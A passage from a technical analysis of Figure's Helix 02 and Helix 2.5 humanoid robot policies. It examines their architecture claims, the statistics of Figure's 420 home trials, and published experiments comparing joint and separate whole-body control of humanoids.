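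Assuming that actions succeed or fail independently can also make the result too high or too low. A plate placed at an angle makes the next plate harder to fit, so one error can lead to another. But failures also tend to cluster in bad runs. For example, a robot might succeed at 99.9% of actions in half of its runs, when the lighting and dishes suit it, and at 90.1% in the other half, when they don't. It would still average 95%, but it would complete 47% of runs without a mistake, rather than the 4% calculated by assuming independence. A team that prepares its kitchen carefully can make the good conditions much more common. The calculation shows how demanding a 61-action task is, but only repeated trials could measure Helix 02's actual success rate. Figure later ran such trials for Helix 2.5 on other chores in unfamiliar homes, where the robot succeeded in 237 of 420.

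### One system or three?

Figure calls Helix 02 "a single neural system", a phrase it repeats in *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*. The Helix 02 announcement also says that "a single unified visuomotor neural network" connects every sensor directly to every actuator, yet it describes three systems that run at different speeds. The Decoder's article likewise introduces Helix 02 as a single neural network and then describes its "three-tier architecture".

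System 1 receives the camera images and touch readings and sends joint targets to System 0, and only System 0 commands the motors. The fingertip sensors therefore influence the ankles through two networks, so the claim about a direct connection is not literally true.

There are still good reasons to call the design unified. Older systems, including the first Helix, used separate controllers for the arms and legs. Helix 02 divides the work by speed instead. Each layer deals with the whole body, and System 1 chooses the arm and leg targets together from the same information, so no rule is needed for switching from a walking program to a grasping program. When a reach goes wrong in training, the correction can change where the robot puts its feet as well as how it moves its arm. This addresses the problem Figure set out to solve, regardless of how many networks the design uses.

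Figure's wording also follows a habit in the field of calling a system with several parts one model. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's system for humanoids as a model with a "dual-system architecture", in which one module interprets images and language and another produces the movements. Figure likewise said the first Helix used "a single set of neural network weights", although it had two networks. In that case the phrase had some technical basis, because Figure trained the two together.

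The case against calling Helix 02 a single unified system is strongest at the boundary between System 1 and System 0. Figure trained System 0 in simulation and hasn't said whether it ever trained the two together, so a dropped plate may lead to changes in System 1 without changing how System 0 balances. Later in 2026, Figure also upgraded System 0 on its own by adding camera input for stairs. System 2 has a separate origin too. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese report on Helix 2.5, says Helix 02 started from a ready-made vision-language model. Figure had earlier presented this kind of separation as an advantage because its engineers could improve System 1 and System 2 independently.

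Training System 1 and System 0 separately leaves room for the "planning-control gap" between what System 1 commands and what System 0 can follow. If System 0 cuts a reach short to keep the robot upright, two networks have in effect determined the same movement using different information and objectives. A network trained as a whole could learn to balance the risk of missing a cup against the risk of falling. In Helix 02, System 1 can learn to avoid poses that System 0 won't hold, but only if its training includes examples of what happens when it commands them.

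Speed alone doesn't require a separate 1 kHz layer below System 1, since SONIC balances a humanoid with 50 commands a second, a quarter of System 1's rate. The faster layer can react sooner to a sudden contact. The split is also convenient for training, because a simulator can supply years of falls and stumbles much more easily than realistic images of a kitchen.

Atkeson's Atlas already had a whole-body layer beneath its separate controllers for walking and for using the hands. Helix 02 uses one learned network in place of those two controllers, and the word "single" describes this part of the system best. The kitchen video can't show how much this change contributed. To measure that, Figure would have to run the same chores with a version of Helix whose legs receive only velocity commands, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

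## Helix 02 in other rooms and Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

After the kitchen run, Figure filmed Helix 02 tidying a living room and a bedroom, where the robot pushes and pulls objects that resist. This challenges its balance more than handling a bowl does. But each of these videos, like the kitchen one, shows a single performance. Figure first published a count for chores that involve walking around a home in September 2026, after trying the next version, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes where it had collected no data.

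### Doors, furniture and a pedal

In the living room, the robot sidesteps through a narrow gap between a coffee table and a couch while "continuing manipulation", according to Figure. The gap leaves no room for a long step forward to prevent a fall if the robot starts to tip. For example, if the gap were 40 cm wide and the robot's soles were 22 cm long, it would have only 9 cm in front of its toes when standing in the middle.

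Figure doesn't say what the robot was handling at that point. Holding a towel while sidestepping would be much easier than picking up a toy. If the robot moved sideways at 0.2 m/s, its hand would have to move 20 cm relative to its body every second to stay on the toy. The sidestep is also weak evidence about what commands the legs, because an ordinary velocity command includes a sideways speed.

Opening a door inward is a better test. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, the robot presses down a lever handle, pulls the door towards itself and repositions its body as the door swings. If the handle is 75 cm from the hinges, opening the door to 45° moves it about 53 cm towards the robot and 22 cm sideways. If the robot kept its feet still, the door would soon reach its body. Pulling with 30 newtons at a height of 1 m also moves the pressure point of the 60 kg robot from the earlier examples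 about 5 cm towards its toes. Unless the robot lets go of the handle, it has to step while that force acts on its hand, with only one foot on the floor for part of the time.

The robot then pushes an office chair under a desk. Figure says it generates the force "through foot placement and body posture rather than arm motion alone", and a short calculation shows why this is necessary. Pushing moves the pressure point backward, and the example robot's heels are only 7 cm behind its ankles. With its feet side by side and its centre of mass above its ankles, it can push with at most about 46 newtons at a height of 0.9 m. If it puts one foot 30 cm behind the other and keeps its centre of mass above the front ankle, the limit rises to about 240 newtons, as long as its soles don't slip and its motors are strong enough. The controller therefore needs information about the push before it starts, so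 that it can choose the stance in time.

To throw away rubbish, the robot shifts its weight onto one leg, presses the bin's pedal with the other foot and drops the item in. Balancing on one foot is hard, but choosing where to stand may be harder, because the robot must reach both the pedal and the bin's opening from the same spot. It can't move its standing foot without letting the lid close. Pressing the pedal, like raising a foot in the kitchen, is good evidence that the legs receive more than a velocity command. Luo and colleagues' G1 succeeded at a similar task in 6 of 10 attempts, but Figure gives no success rate for its robot.

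Two robots share the work in the bedroom, including making the bed together, and finish in less than two minutes. They run the same learned policy but exchange no messages, so each has to predict the other's actions from its own camera images. When one pulls on the comforter, it tugs the other's hands horizontally. The second robot may see the pull coming through its cameras, but its balance layer receives no advance warning.

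Figure says Helix 02 learned these behaviours from new data, with no new algorithms, and that the bedroom sequence has no "scripted handoffs between subtasks". If so, engineers didn't write separate door and chair routines and join them with rules. Figure didn't publish success rates or the number of attempts with either video, and it didn't say how many examples each behaviour needed or where it recorded them.

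### 420 trials in rented homes

For the Helix 2.5 trial, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to *机器人进家门就能直接干活？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, the robots were Figure 03s. They worked with the sofas, beds and tables already in each home, while Figure brought the toys, towels and bedding.

Before each trial, people scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels without controlling how they landed, or messed up the bedding. PyTorchKR sets out the rules that Figure used to judge the results:

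| Task | What the robot had to finish | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Fold four towels and put them all in a basket | 3 minutes per towel |
| Make the bed | Place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, and spread the duvet | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

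Figure gave no credit for partial success. A robot that folded a towel but left it out of the basket failed the trial, and so did one that put away every toy but the last. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

For each task, Figure tested two policies with the same architecture, training method, task examples and test conditions. Figure first trained one on Index, its collection of video of people doing everyday tasks, and started the other from random weights.

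| Task | With Index | 95% interval | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 59–75% | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Fold towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54–70% | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidy the living room | 56 of 140 (40%) | 32–48% | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Total | 237 of 420 (56%) | 52–61% | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the overall success rate without Index as 9%, but PyTorchKR points out that Figure's chart shows 35 successes in 420, which is 8.3%. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reports 8%. The difference is too small to change the conclusion.

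### How precise the 56% is

The intervals in the table come from a standard formula. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 0.564 and n at 420, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that on each side. The robot was clearly worse at finishing the toy task than the bed or towel tasks. The five-point difference between beds and towels could easily be due to chance.

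But the trials were not independent, because an average of 14 took place in each home, with the same furniture, floor and lighting. If a bed is so close to the wall that the robot can't get to the far side, the robot will probably fail there every time. We learn much less about beds in general from five trials on that bed than from one trial on each of five beds.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

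1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials per home and ρ measures how similar the results within a home are. It is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home ends the same way. With m = 14 and ρ = 0.1, the margin on the total grows from 4.7 to 7.2 points, and the interval becomes 49–64%. With ρ = 0.3 it is 46–67%. The totals don't show how the successes were spread across the homes, so ρ is unknown. A single ρ is also a simplification, because two attempts at the same bed have more in common than an attempt at the bed and one at the towels.

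According to 爱范儿, Figure said it recorded a success in each of the 30 homes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a robot with a 20% success rate in a given home would still have a 96% chance of at least one success in 14 trials. The statement also probably doesn't mean that every task worked in every home. At a 40% success rate and four or five trials per home, we would expect the toy task to fail every time in about three homes.

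These intervals don't account for how the homes were chosen. Figure picked them, all from one region, and they may be easier for the robot than the average family's house. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, comments that the video still looks like 30 well-lit show homes.

The effect of Index is much more certain than the exact success rate. The two policies differ by 48 points, several times any plausible margin of error, and the difference appears in all three tasks. But the policy without Index was a weak baseline because it had no pretraining. Developers commonly start from an existing vision-language model, as Figure did with Helix 02. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on Index is far better than no pretraining, but not how much better it is than the usual starting point.

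### What "zero-shot" means here

Adcock (2026) announced that Figure's robots were "doing tasks without any new training". Figure had already trained the robots to make beds, fold towels and put away toys, using examples it recorded elsewhere, but it had not trained them in the 30 homes or on the objects in the test. PyTorchKR reports that an AI model compared the test objects with those in the task examples, and that people then checked the result.

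Figure also trained a separate version of the network for each of the three chores, starting from the same pretrained model, and used each version unchanged in all 30 homes. Figure didn't test whether a robot could make a bed after only hearing the instruction, which would be a different and much broader ability.

New homes still test how well the robot combines walking and handling. The robot has to lean farther over a lower bed, which moves its centre of mass forward. A chair beside the bed changes where the robot can put its feet and therefore how far it has to reach. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure chose the tasks partly for this reason. Most research on generalisation uses arms fixed to a table or robots on wheels, which need enough open floor to drive and turn.

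Other robots had worked in unfamiliar homes before. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) introduced a model designed for new settings and objects, and DeepTech深科技 notes that the model controlled mobile robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in unseen homes for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. Figure makes the narrower claim that it is the first to do this at this scale with a humanoid using its whole body.

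### What the robot learned from people

Figure had already used video of people to teach Helix to navigate. For Index, it built an app that people use to film themselves doing chores or paid work. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people have uploaded more than 16 million videos from 108 countries, with 30 minutes of video arriving every second. Every 1,000 hours of video contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places.

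Software first removes unusable clips, and people check samples for contributors who try to cheat. Other programs then discard clips too similar to those already accepted, balance the mix of tasks and add written descriptions. Figure lists no stage that extracts body movement from the video, so it is unclear how a video of someone making a bed helps set a robot's knee angles. The network may learn mainly what to look at and in what order to act, and learn the joint movements from the robot examples.

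Figure says that none of the three test tasks makes up more than 1.90% of Index, to show that Helix 2.5's results don't simply come from training on those tasks. But even that small a share could be a lot of video. At 30 minutes per second, one day brings in 43,200 hours. Before filtering, 1.90% of that is about 820 hours, more than the 500 hours of robot examples that trained the first Helix. The pretraining may well have included a lot of bed-making, in thousands of bedrooms. If so, the result would be less surprising, though still as useful.

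Figure also tested whether more video helps by training four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the largest set eight times the smallest. It kept the model size and the later robot training the same. Each doubling of the video reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next movement. Figure used the results from the three smaller sets to predict the error for the largest to within 0.54% of the whole range. It calls this a "scaling law", by analogy with the regular improvement of language models with more data.

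The law describes how well the model predicts movements, which doesn't establish how often the robot will finish a chore. Success was measured only with full pretraining and with none, so the results can't show whether it rises steadily in between. A small improvement in prediction might turn many near misses into successes, or it might affect only movements that already worked. According to 极客公园, Figure has committed to an initial $3.5 billion of computing power, so it is evidently betting that more data will bring more successes.

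### What the trial reveals about Helix 02

Figure described Helix 02's limits most clearly in its account of Helix 2.5. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 02 needed data from its workplace both to unload the dishwasher and to do a logistics job that ran autonomously for 200 hours.

This changes how much we can conclude from the room videos. In a single kitchen, the counter is always the same height and the same distance from the dishwasher. A network can do well there by learning that three steps and a certain lean bring the hand to the counter, without learning to work out the steps and the lean from what it sees. Its arms and legs would be coordinated, but partly because it had memorized the room. We can't tell from a video how much Helix 02 relied on this. It had cameras and could correct its movements, so it was not replaying a recording, but none of the tasks in the videos required it to handle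 a counter it had never seen.

Figure compared the two versions directly on one task. Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, succeeded about as often in the new homes as Helix 02 did in its familiar location. 腾讯科技 doesn't name the task or give a percentage for Helix 02. If the task was one of the three in the trial, Helix 02 probably succeeded between 40% and 67% of the time, even in a place it had trained in. That would be much less reliable than its flawless four minutes in the kitchen, but this is an inference, and the task and scoring may have been different.

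The 8% or 9% in Figure's announcement is the score of a version of Helix 2.5 that had no pretraining and no data from the homes. It is not the score of Helix 02, which had both a pretrained starting point and data from its workplace.

The two versions also differed in their pretraining and test settings. Helix 2.5 began from random weights and trained only on Index before it learned the tasks, while Helix 02 began from an existing vision-language model. Helix 2.5 also had to work in unfamiliar places. Figure can reasonably say that the new approach needs less data per task, but not how much of the reduction comes from Index rather than from other differences between the versions.

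### The objections

Tony Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of Sunday Robotics, objected that a robot with a 56% success rate fails almost half the time. 极客公园 quotes him as saying that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. People can't leave a robot alone with children, pets or breakable objects if they can't predict whether the job will go well.

Zhao's company, Sunday, also makes a household robot, and its own results look far better. Its ACT-2 model folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 trials (99.1%), including in unfamiliar homes. Both Chinese articles warn against a direct comparison, because each Sunday trial involves one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. If the four towels succeed or fail independently, a 62% chance of finishing all four implies a success rate of about 89% per towel. By this rough estimate,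 Figure's robot still fails on about one towel in nine, compared with about one garment in 112 for Sunday's. The basket or the extra movement the task requires may explain part of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it, so Zhao has a point about reliability.

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the robot motion-control company Synapticon and is now developing humanoids, makes a more radical objection. He praised Figure for publishing its success rates but argued that they prove the opposite of what Figure claims. In his view, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, so a 44% failure rate shows that robots trained by imitation don't generalise.

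That definition combines how often the robot fails with how much more often it fails in a new home than in a familiar one. A robot that folds towels successfully 60% of the time everywhere is unreliable, but the change of home doesn't cause its failures. To separate the two, Figure would have to run Helix 2.5 in a home it had trained in and compare the rates. The nearest available substitute is the comparison with Helix 02, which favours Figure because the older version did only about as well in familiar surroundings. This is weak evidence, since the two versions also differ in other ways, but it suggests that many of the 183 failures would have happened in a familiar home too.

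极客公园 reports no reply from Figure to either objection. It describes an earlier exchange in which Zhao asked why Helix 02 had handled only plastic dishes, and Adcock answered with a video of a robot handling glassware. Zhao's new objection is about how often the robot fails, so answering it would take another set of trials, not a video. Figure's own conclusion is more modest than some of its publicity. 腾讯科技 reports that the company doesn't consider the problem of building a general-purpose humanoid solved, and presents Helix 2.5 as first evidence that whole-body skills learned from people can transfer to new places.

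### Balance, reach or grasp?

Figure's totals don't show how many of the 183 failures were falls rather than dropped towels or overlooked toys. If one in ten had been a fall, the robots would have fallen about once every 23 trials. At that rate, a household that asked for three chores a day would see a fall about once a week.

The living room has the lowest success rate, 40%, and requires the most walking and bending. But it also has 14 toys on average, and one mistake is enough to fail. If each toy is an independent attempt, the robot deals with each one correctly about 94% of the time. The same method gives 89% for each of the four towels and about 90% for each of the four parts of bed-making. By this estimate, cloth gave the robot more trouble per item than toys did, perhaps because a towel changes shape whenever the robot touches it. Walking to an object and picking it up was therefore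 probably not the robot's weakest skill.

The policies without Index probably used the same balance layer as the pretrained ones, though this isn't confirmed. If so, better balance can't explain the pretrained policies' 202 extra successes. They must have come from better choices, such as where to stand, what to grasp and when to try again. Bad choices by the policies without Index may still have caused some falls, because a poorly chosen pose can be impossible to hold.

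Reaching errors are the easiest to identify, because the robot sometimes corrected them visibly. 腾讯科技 and 极客公园 both describe it backing away after a bad attempt, changing its stance or walking around to the other side of the bed. In these cases the robot solved a reaching problem by moving its feet, which a fixed arm can't do. Figure credits Index for much of this ability, but hasn't published how often the robot tried such corrections or how often they worked.

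Figure also released about four hours of video from the homes. 智东西 describes one clip in which folding four towels takes more than five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last over seven hours, so the video probably shows only some of the trials, and counting the falls in it would not give a reliable fall rate.

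## Published experiments that compare joint and separate control

The Helix 2.5 trials varied a network's training data but not the kind of command the robot's legs received, so they can't show how much a robot gains when one network controls its arms and legs together. Several research groups have come closer to testing this by changing part of a system, repeating the same tasks a set number of times and publishing the scores. Figure has published no such test for Helix 02.

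Joint control here means that a policy sends detailed commands to the whole body, including the legs. Under separate control, the policy sends the legs only coarse commands, such as a velocity and a height. In both cases, a faster controller below the policy usually keeps the robot upright.

### Three ways to command one robot

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHLM*, came closest to a direct test. They cite Helix 02 as an example of the design they study, in which a vision-language-action model issues whole-body commands and a lower-level controller carries them out. Their robot was a Unitree G1 with two-finger grippers. They compared three interfaces for teleoperating it, because a policy trained on recordings can output only the kinds of command the operator was able to give:

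- Separate control records 21 numbers at each step: angles for the waist and arms, a body height and a walking velocity.
- Head-and-hands control records 24 numbers: the positions and orientations of the head and wrists, and a walking velocity. A planner generates the leg movements.
- Joint control records 32 numbers: targets for all 29 body joints, plus the body's tilt and turning rate. Trackers follow the operator's whole body, and software retargets the movement to the robot.

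For each interface, Hu and colleagues recorded 40 demonstrations per task and trained one policy. They ran each policy five times per task, with the objects in the same five arrangements. The scores give partial credit for progress. In the can task, for example, the robot earns one point for walking to the table and back, one for picking up the can and one for putting it on a mat.

| | Separate control | Head and hands | Joint control |
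|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can to a mat | 67% | 40% | 87% |
| Move a cup to a low shelf | 93% | Not possible | 80% |
| Put a bottle in a pedal bin | Not possible | Not possible | 85% |
| Footsteps per run, can task | 42.3 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Rocking of the body in the can recordings | 0.439 | 0.235 | 0.187 |

The pedal bin gives the clearest result. None of the 21 numbers used in separate control can specify a foot pressing a pedal, so more demonstrations wouldn't help.

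The low-shelf result is more surprising, because Hu and colleagues give squatting to reach a low shelf as an example of whole-body coordination. Separate control did at least as well on this task, since a height command is enough to make the robot squat. Over five runs worth three points each, separate control earned 14 of 15 points and joint control earned 12. On the can task, joint control led by 13 points to 10. These differences are small enough that one or two mishaps could reverse either result.

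Joint control also produced a smoother walk and, according to Hu and colleagues, far fewer hardware failures. But separate control also used a different leg controller, while joint control and head-and-hands control both ran on SONIC, NVIDIA's motion tracker. The robot rocked only a little more with head-and-hands control than with joint control, even though the operator only gave its legs a velocity. Much of the smoothness therefore probably came from SONIC and its planner rather than from commanding every leg joint.

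Of the two interfaces that share SONIC, joint control earned 13 points on the can task and head-and-hands control earned 6. A couple of mishaps can't explain a gap that large. However, the head-and-hands policy also had less control over its arms and often stalled in front of the can, so we can't attribute the gap to the legs alone.

Luo and colleagues' poor results with explicit body poses left open whether joint targets, which Helix 02 uses, would also do badly. Hu and colleagues also compared joint targets with poses of a human body model on four tasks. Joint targets scored 88% and body poses 75%. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, because a body pose takes 81 numbers to describe and many of them overlap. Explicit targets can apparently work well if they describe the robot's own joints.

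Under joint control, smoother movement meant more delay. SONIC tracks a movement more smoothly if it receives the next few moments in advance, but the robot then lags behind its operator. The G1 stuttered and stamped its feet with no preview, and progress on the can task fell to 13% with a preview of 0.6 seconds. Hu and colleagues chose 0.2 seconds, which gave 67% progress in this test. Each policy in the test was trained on the can task alone.

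### Learning from robots without legs

Most large collections of robot data come from arms on fixed or wheeled bases. If training on that data didn't help a model control a walking robot, joint control would require far more humanoid data. Hu and colleagues tested whether it helps, using Physical Intelligence's π0.5, whose robot data came mainly from such machines and included no humanoids. They kept the model's existing outputs for the arms and grippers and added new ones for the legs, waist and body tilt.

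After training on the humanoid demonstrations, this model averaged 91% progress over four tasks. A version that started from the same vision-language model, but without π0.5's robot training, reached 60%. One that started from random weights reached 42%; it learned a rough walk but handled objects poorly. The π0.5 version grasped objects better and retried after failed grasps. Manipulation skill therefore transferred from robots with no legs, and 40 demonstrations per task were enough for the model to learn to control the rest of the body, with SONIC handling balance.

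In the same experiment, the versions that scored 91% and 60% had almost the same prediction error, which is further reason to doubt that Figure's "scaling law" can be used to forecast success.

### The fruit task

Hu and colleagues also compared their complete system with two models that use separate control, GR00T N1.6 and Ψ0. GR00T N1.6 is a humanoid model that NVIDIA released in December 2025. Ψ0, from 2026, learned from first-person human video and then from humanoid demonstrations.

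The instruction named two of five fruits. The robot had to kneel to take one from a table 40 cm high, take the other from a table 70 cm high, put both into containers on a 95 cm shelf and walk back. Each run was worth eight points, and each system had ten runs.

| System | Control | Points out of 80 | Progress | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ0 | Separate | 39 | 48.8% | 2.70 hours |
| GR00T N1.6 | Separate | 46 | 57.5% | 2.70 hours |
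| OpenHLM, mixed recordings | Joint | 70 | 87.5% | 1.14 hours |
| OpenHLM, all recorded on the robot | Joint | 78 | 97.5% | 2.73 hours |

OpenHLM outperformed the other two systems with less than half the recording time. The saving came from recording 84 of the 120 demonstrations without a robot, rather than from joint control. In those 84, a person did only the handling, using hand-held grippers and body trackers. When operators recorded every demonstration on the robot, recording took as long as it did for the other two systems.

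It is also unclear how much of OpenHLM's lead came from joint control. The other two systems failed mainly at manipulation, repeating a stock arm movement instead of reaching for the fruit named in the instruction. Only Ψ0 had an obvious problem with walking, as it stopped short of the tall shelf. The systems also had different pretraining. In addition, Hu and colleagues trained Ψ0 on examples recorded through GR00T's controller instead of Ψ0's own, though they believe this made little difference.

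Other groups' tests rank the same models differently. *WholeBodyWAM* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.2% success for Ψ0 and 47.5% for GR00T N1.6 on six simulated tasks, which puts Ψ0 almost 35 points ahead instead of nine behind. On eight simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues found that π0.5, the model OpenHLM builds on, came last of five with 52.9%, compared with 69.3% for Ψ0. A model's score as a baseline evidently depends heavily on the tasks and on how researchers adapt it to the robot.

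### MotionWAM's shared motion tokens

Coarse leg commands leave the feet unable to act on objects, so Zheng and colleagues built MotionWAM, which replaces both those commands and the arms' joint targets with SONIC's motion tokens. At each time step, the policy outputs 64 numbers, each rounded to one of 32 levels, and SONIC expands them into targets for 29 joints. Two more numbers control the grippers. None of the 64 numbers controls only the legs or only the arms, so a step, a bend and a reach can form a single movement. Helix 02 uses explicit joint targets instead.

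MotionWAM chooses its tokens using a video model that learned from about 2,136 hours of first-person video how a scene is likely to change. Before each movement, MotionWAM runs the video model once and uses its internal signals, because generating a full video of the future would be too slow. This lets it make 4.9 decisions a second, compared with 0.7 for a model of similar size that does generate the video.

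Zheng and colleagues recorded 200 demonstrations for each of nine tasks and tested every system 20 times per task on a Unitree G1. MotionWAM succeeded in 137 of 180 trials (76.1%). The next-best system, GR00T N1.7, succeeded in 79 (43.9%).

Zheng and colleagues credit part of MotionWAM's 32-point lead to foot and torso movements that separate control can't express. Their experiment doesn't support that explanation, because it included no system with separate control. All the rival systems used the same whole-body commands and SONIC controller as MotionWAM, so the gap measures the benefit of MotionWAM's video model and training.

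Joint control isn't enough by itself, since π0.5 succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials with the same motion tokens. Using a foot was harder for MotionWAM than most other actions. In a more detailed breakdown, it kicked a ball into a goal in 12 of 20 trials and threw rubbish into a bin in 9, compared with 15 to 18 for the other three tasks. Many of its failures occurred when the object left the view of the robot's only camera, which is on its head. Helix 02's palm cameras may help with this.

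### WholeBodyVLA's simpler walking commands

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept separate control and tried to improve it in *WholeBodyVLA*. On their robot, the AgiBot X2, one network outputs arm angles and a walking command at about 10 Hz. A separate leg controller carries out that command at 50 Hz.

The walking command is even coarser than a velocity. Three numbers, each limited to −1, 0 or 1, control forward or backward movement, left or right movement, and turning. A fourth number sets the height. Jiang and colleagues argue that a robot approaching a box needs to start, stop and turn reliably, but doesn't need to match any speed exactly. They say a controller trained to follow random speeds gets little practice at stopping in the right place.

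They therefore trained the leg controller in two stages. It first learned a basic walk at varying speeds. In the second stage the speeds stayed fixed, and training penalised the change in heading between the start and end of a movement,

|ψ_end − ψ_start|,

so that the robot wouldn't drift when it had no command to turn. Meanwhile, the simulated arms replayed recorded robot movements, which taught the legs to resist the kinds of disturbance that real handling causes.

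The tests covered three tasks. The robot had to carry a bag sideways and squat to put it in a carton, lift a box and turn to load it onto a cart, and push a loaded cart. Each system had 25 trials per task. The table shows how many trials reached the end of each task.

| System | Bag | Box | Cart | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WholeBodyVLA | 13 | 17 | 22 | 52 |
| Person steers, WholeBodyVLA handles | 12 | 9 | 22 | 43 |
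| OpenVLA-OFT with the new leg controller | 6 | 12 | 14 | 32 |
| GR00T N1.5 with the new leg controller | 10 | 4 | 11 | 25 |
| WholeBodyVLA with velocity commands | 1 | 3 | 15 | 19 |

The last row is the most useful comparison. Replacing the new leg controller with one that follows velocities cut completed tasks from 52 to 19, even though the upper network was trained the same way. A robot can therefore improve greatly without joint control of its legs, and some of the benefit attributed to joint control may come from replacing a poor walking controller.

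Jiang and colleagues report that their system outperformed earlier systems by 21.3 percentage points when each half of a task is scored separately. That figure compares it with OpenVLA-OFT, a general robot model they adapted to the same leg controller. Its lead over the modular system, which treats walking and handling as separate stages, was 14 points on the same measure.

In the modular system, a person wearing a headset steered the robot into place with a joystick, then WholeBodyVLA handled the objects. Jiang and colleagues consider this close to the best that a modular design could do. The modular system matched the full system on the cart and nearly matched it on the bag, but did much worse on the box. The person hadn't helped record the training examples and may have parked the robot in positions from which the network hadn't learned to squat and grasp.

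The cart's wheels supported its load of more than 50 kg, so the load tested the robot's balance less than its weight suggests. If we assume a rolling resistance of 2%, keeping 50 kg moving takes about 10 newtons, and reaching 0.3 m/s in one second takes another 15. At a height of 1 m, 25 newtons would move the pressure point of the 60 kg robot from the earlier examples by about 4 cm, half as far as the trolley moved it. A separate leg controller coped with the cart in 22 of 25 trials.

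WholeBodyVLA also explains how to learn whole-body tasks from video, which Figure hasn't explained for Index. An encoder compares two frames a moment apart and picks a code from a learned list to describe what changed. A decoder then tries to rebuild the later frame from the earlier frame and the code, so the code has to capture the movement. The main network learns to predict these codes from images and instructions. It then trains on 50 teleoperated examples per task to learn which arm angles and walking commands go with each code.

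Jiang and colleagues trained one encoder for handling and another for walking. In a handling video, the arms move while the camera hardly moves. In a walking video, the whole scene shifts, and a single encoder can mistake that shift for arm movement. People wearing cameras filmed about 300 hours of walking video as they walked up to objects, without having to use them. Without the video training, the average score for the two halves of each task fell from 78.0% to 39.3%.

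WholeBodyVLA differs from Helix 02 in what commands the legs, but in both systems one trained network issues the arm and walking commands together, and no programmed rule makes the robot stop before it uses its hands. Jiang and colleagues list a version in which the network commands the leg joints directly, but they give no score for it. Even a score would not have been conclusive for Helix 02, because that version had no balance controller beneath the network.

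### Atlas with learned policies

In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute released a video of the Atlas humanoid unpacking parts from a crate and sorting them. Toyota (2025) describes this as a long, continuous sequence that combines handling and walking. The robot coped when the crate moved or partly closed and when items lay on the floor outside it, so it had to adapt its plan to what it saw, at least in this video.

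Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* calls the learned controllers "end-to-end language-conditioned policies". That phrase describes how a network turns images and instructions into actions, but it doesn't specify what commands the legs. An end-to-end policy could send a target to every joint, or it could send desired hand and foot positions to a model-based controller, like the one on Atkeson's Atlas.

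Jiang and colleagues note that the Atlas system worked in a limited space and relied on expensive motion-capture recordings. They class it with systems that control the whole body directly, so it is probably closer to Helix 02 than to WholeBodyVLA. However, if a model-based controller turns the Atlas policy's output into joint forces, engineers wrote part of the coordination that Helix 02's System 0 learned, according to Figure.

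### Where each kind of control does better

The case for joint control is strongest when the robot has to use its feet on objects, as Helix 02 does with the dishwasher door and the bin pedal.

The evidence is much weaker for tasks that only require the robot to walk, bend and grasp. Besides the low-shelf result, *WholeBodyWAM* reports a simulated comparison of three lower-level controllers. SONIC received targets for the legs and waist, while the other two received velocity, height and torso orientation. Li, Yao and colleagues trained their model separately for each controller, and it succeeded in 89.2% of trials on average. From the variance they report, the best and worst controllers were only 7 to 8 percentage points apart, compared with 12 to 15 for another model, Cosmos-3. None of the six tasks required the robot to use a foot on an object.

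A network that controls the whole body may still benefit from some internal separation. Li, Yao and colleagues' model produces arm commands and body commands as two linked streams. When they merged the streams, the success rate with SONIC fell from 91.9% to 80.8%.

*BAT* (2026) compares one joint policy with one separate policy on 5,171 recorded movements. The separate policy generally followed arm and upper-body movements more accurately, while the joint policy followed leg movements more accurately and was more stable when running and jogging. *BAT* combines the two by switching between them as the robot moves. Separate control might be better for a robot that stands still to place a plate.

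Separate control is also easier to train. *HuMiT* (2026) describes it as simplifying learning but limiting movements that combine the limbs with balance, and *FORGE* (2026) credits it with more stable walking. A policy with 21 outputs has less to learn than one with 32, and engineers can fix the walk without retraining hand control.

None of these experiments compares joint and separate control in a tight space. Joint control might help there because it lets a policy turn the torso or place one foot precisely between two pieces of furniture. Figure's coffee-table video doesn't show that joint control is necessary, however.

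Some of these studies also report how robots fail, which Figure doesn't. Jiang and colleagues examined 50 failed runs for each of four ways of approaching an object. When the robot walked forward, sidestepped or turned, most failures came from stopping in the wrong place or facing the wrong way, which left the object or basket out of reach. Stumbles and severe collisions were much rarer. *Kimodo-Policy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated humanoid using SONIC failed about 30% of runs on seven tasks that depend heavily on the legs, but fell in only 4.3%. Falls therefore caused at most one failure in seven. If Helix 02 is similar, its most common problem will be poor positioning rather than loss of balance.

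### Applying the results to Helix 02

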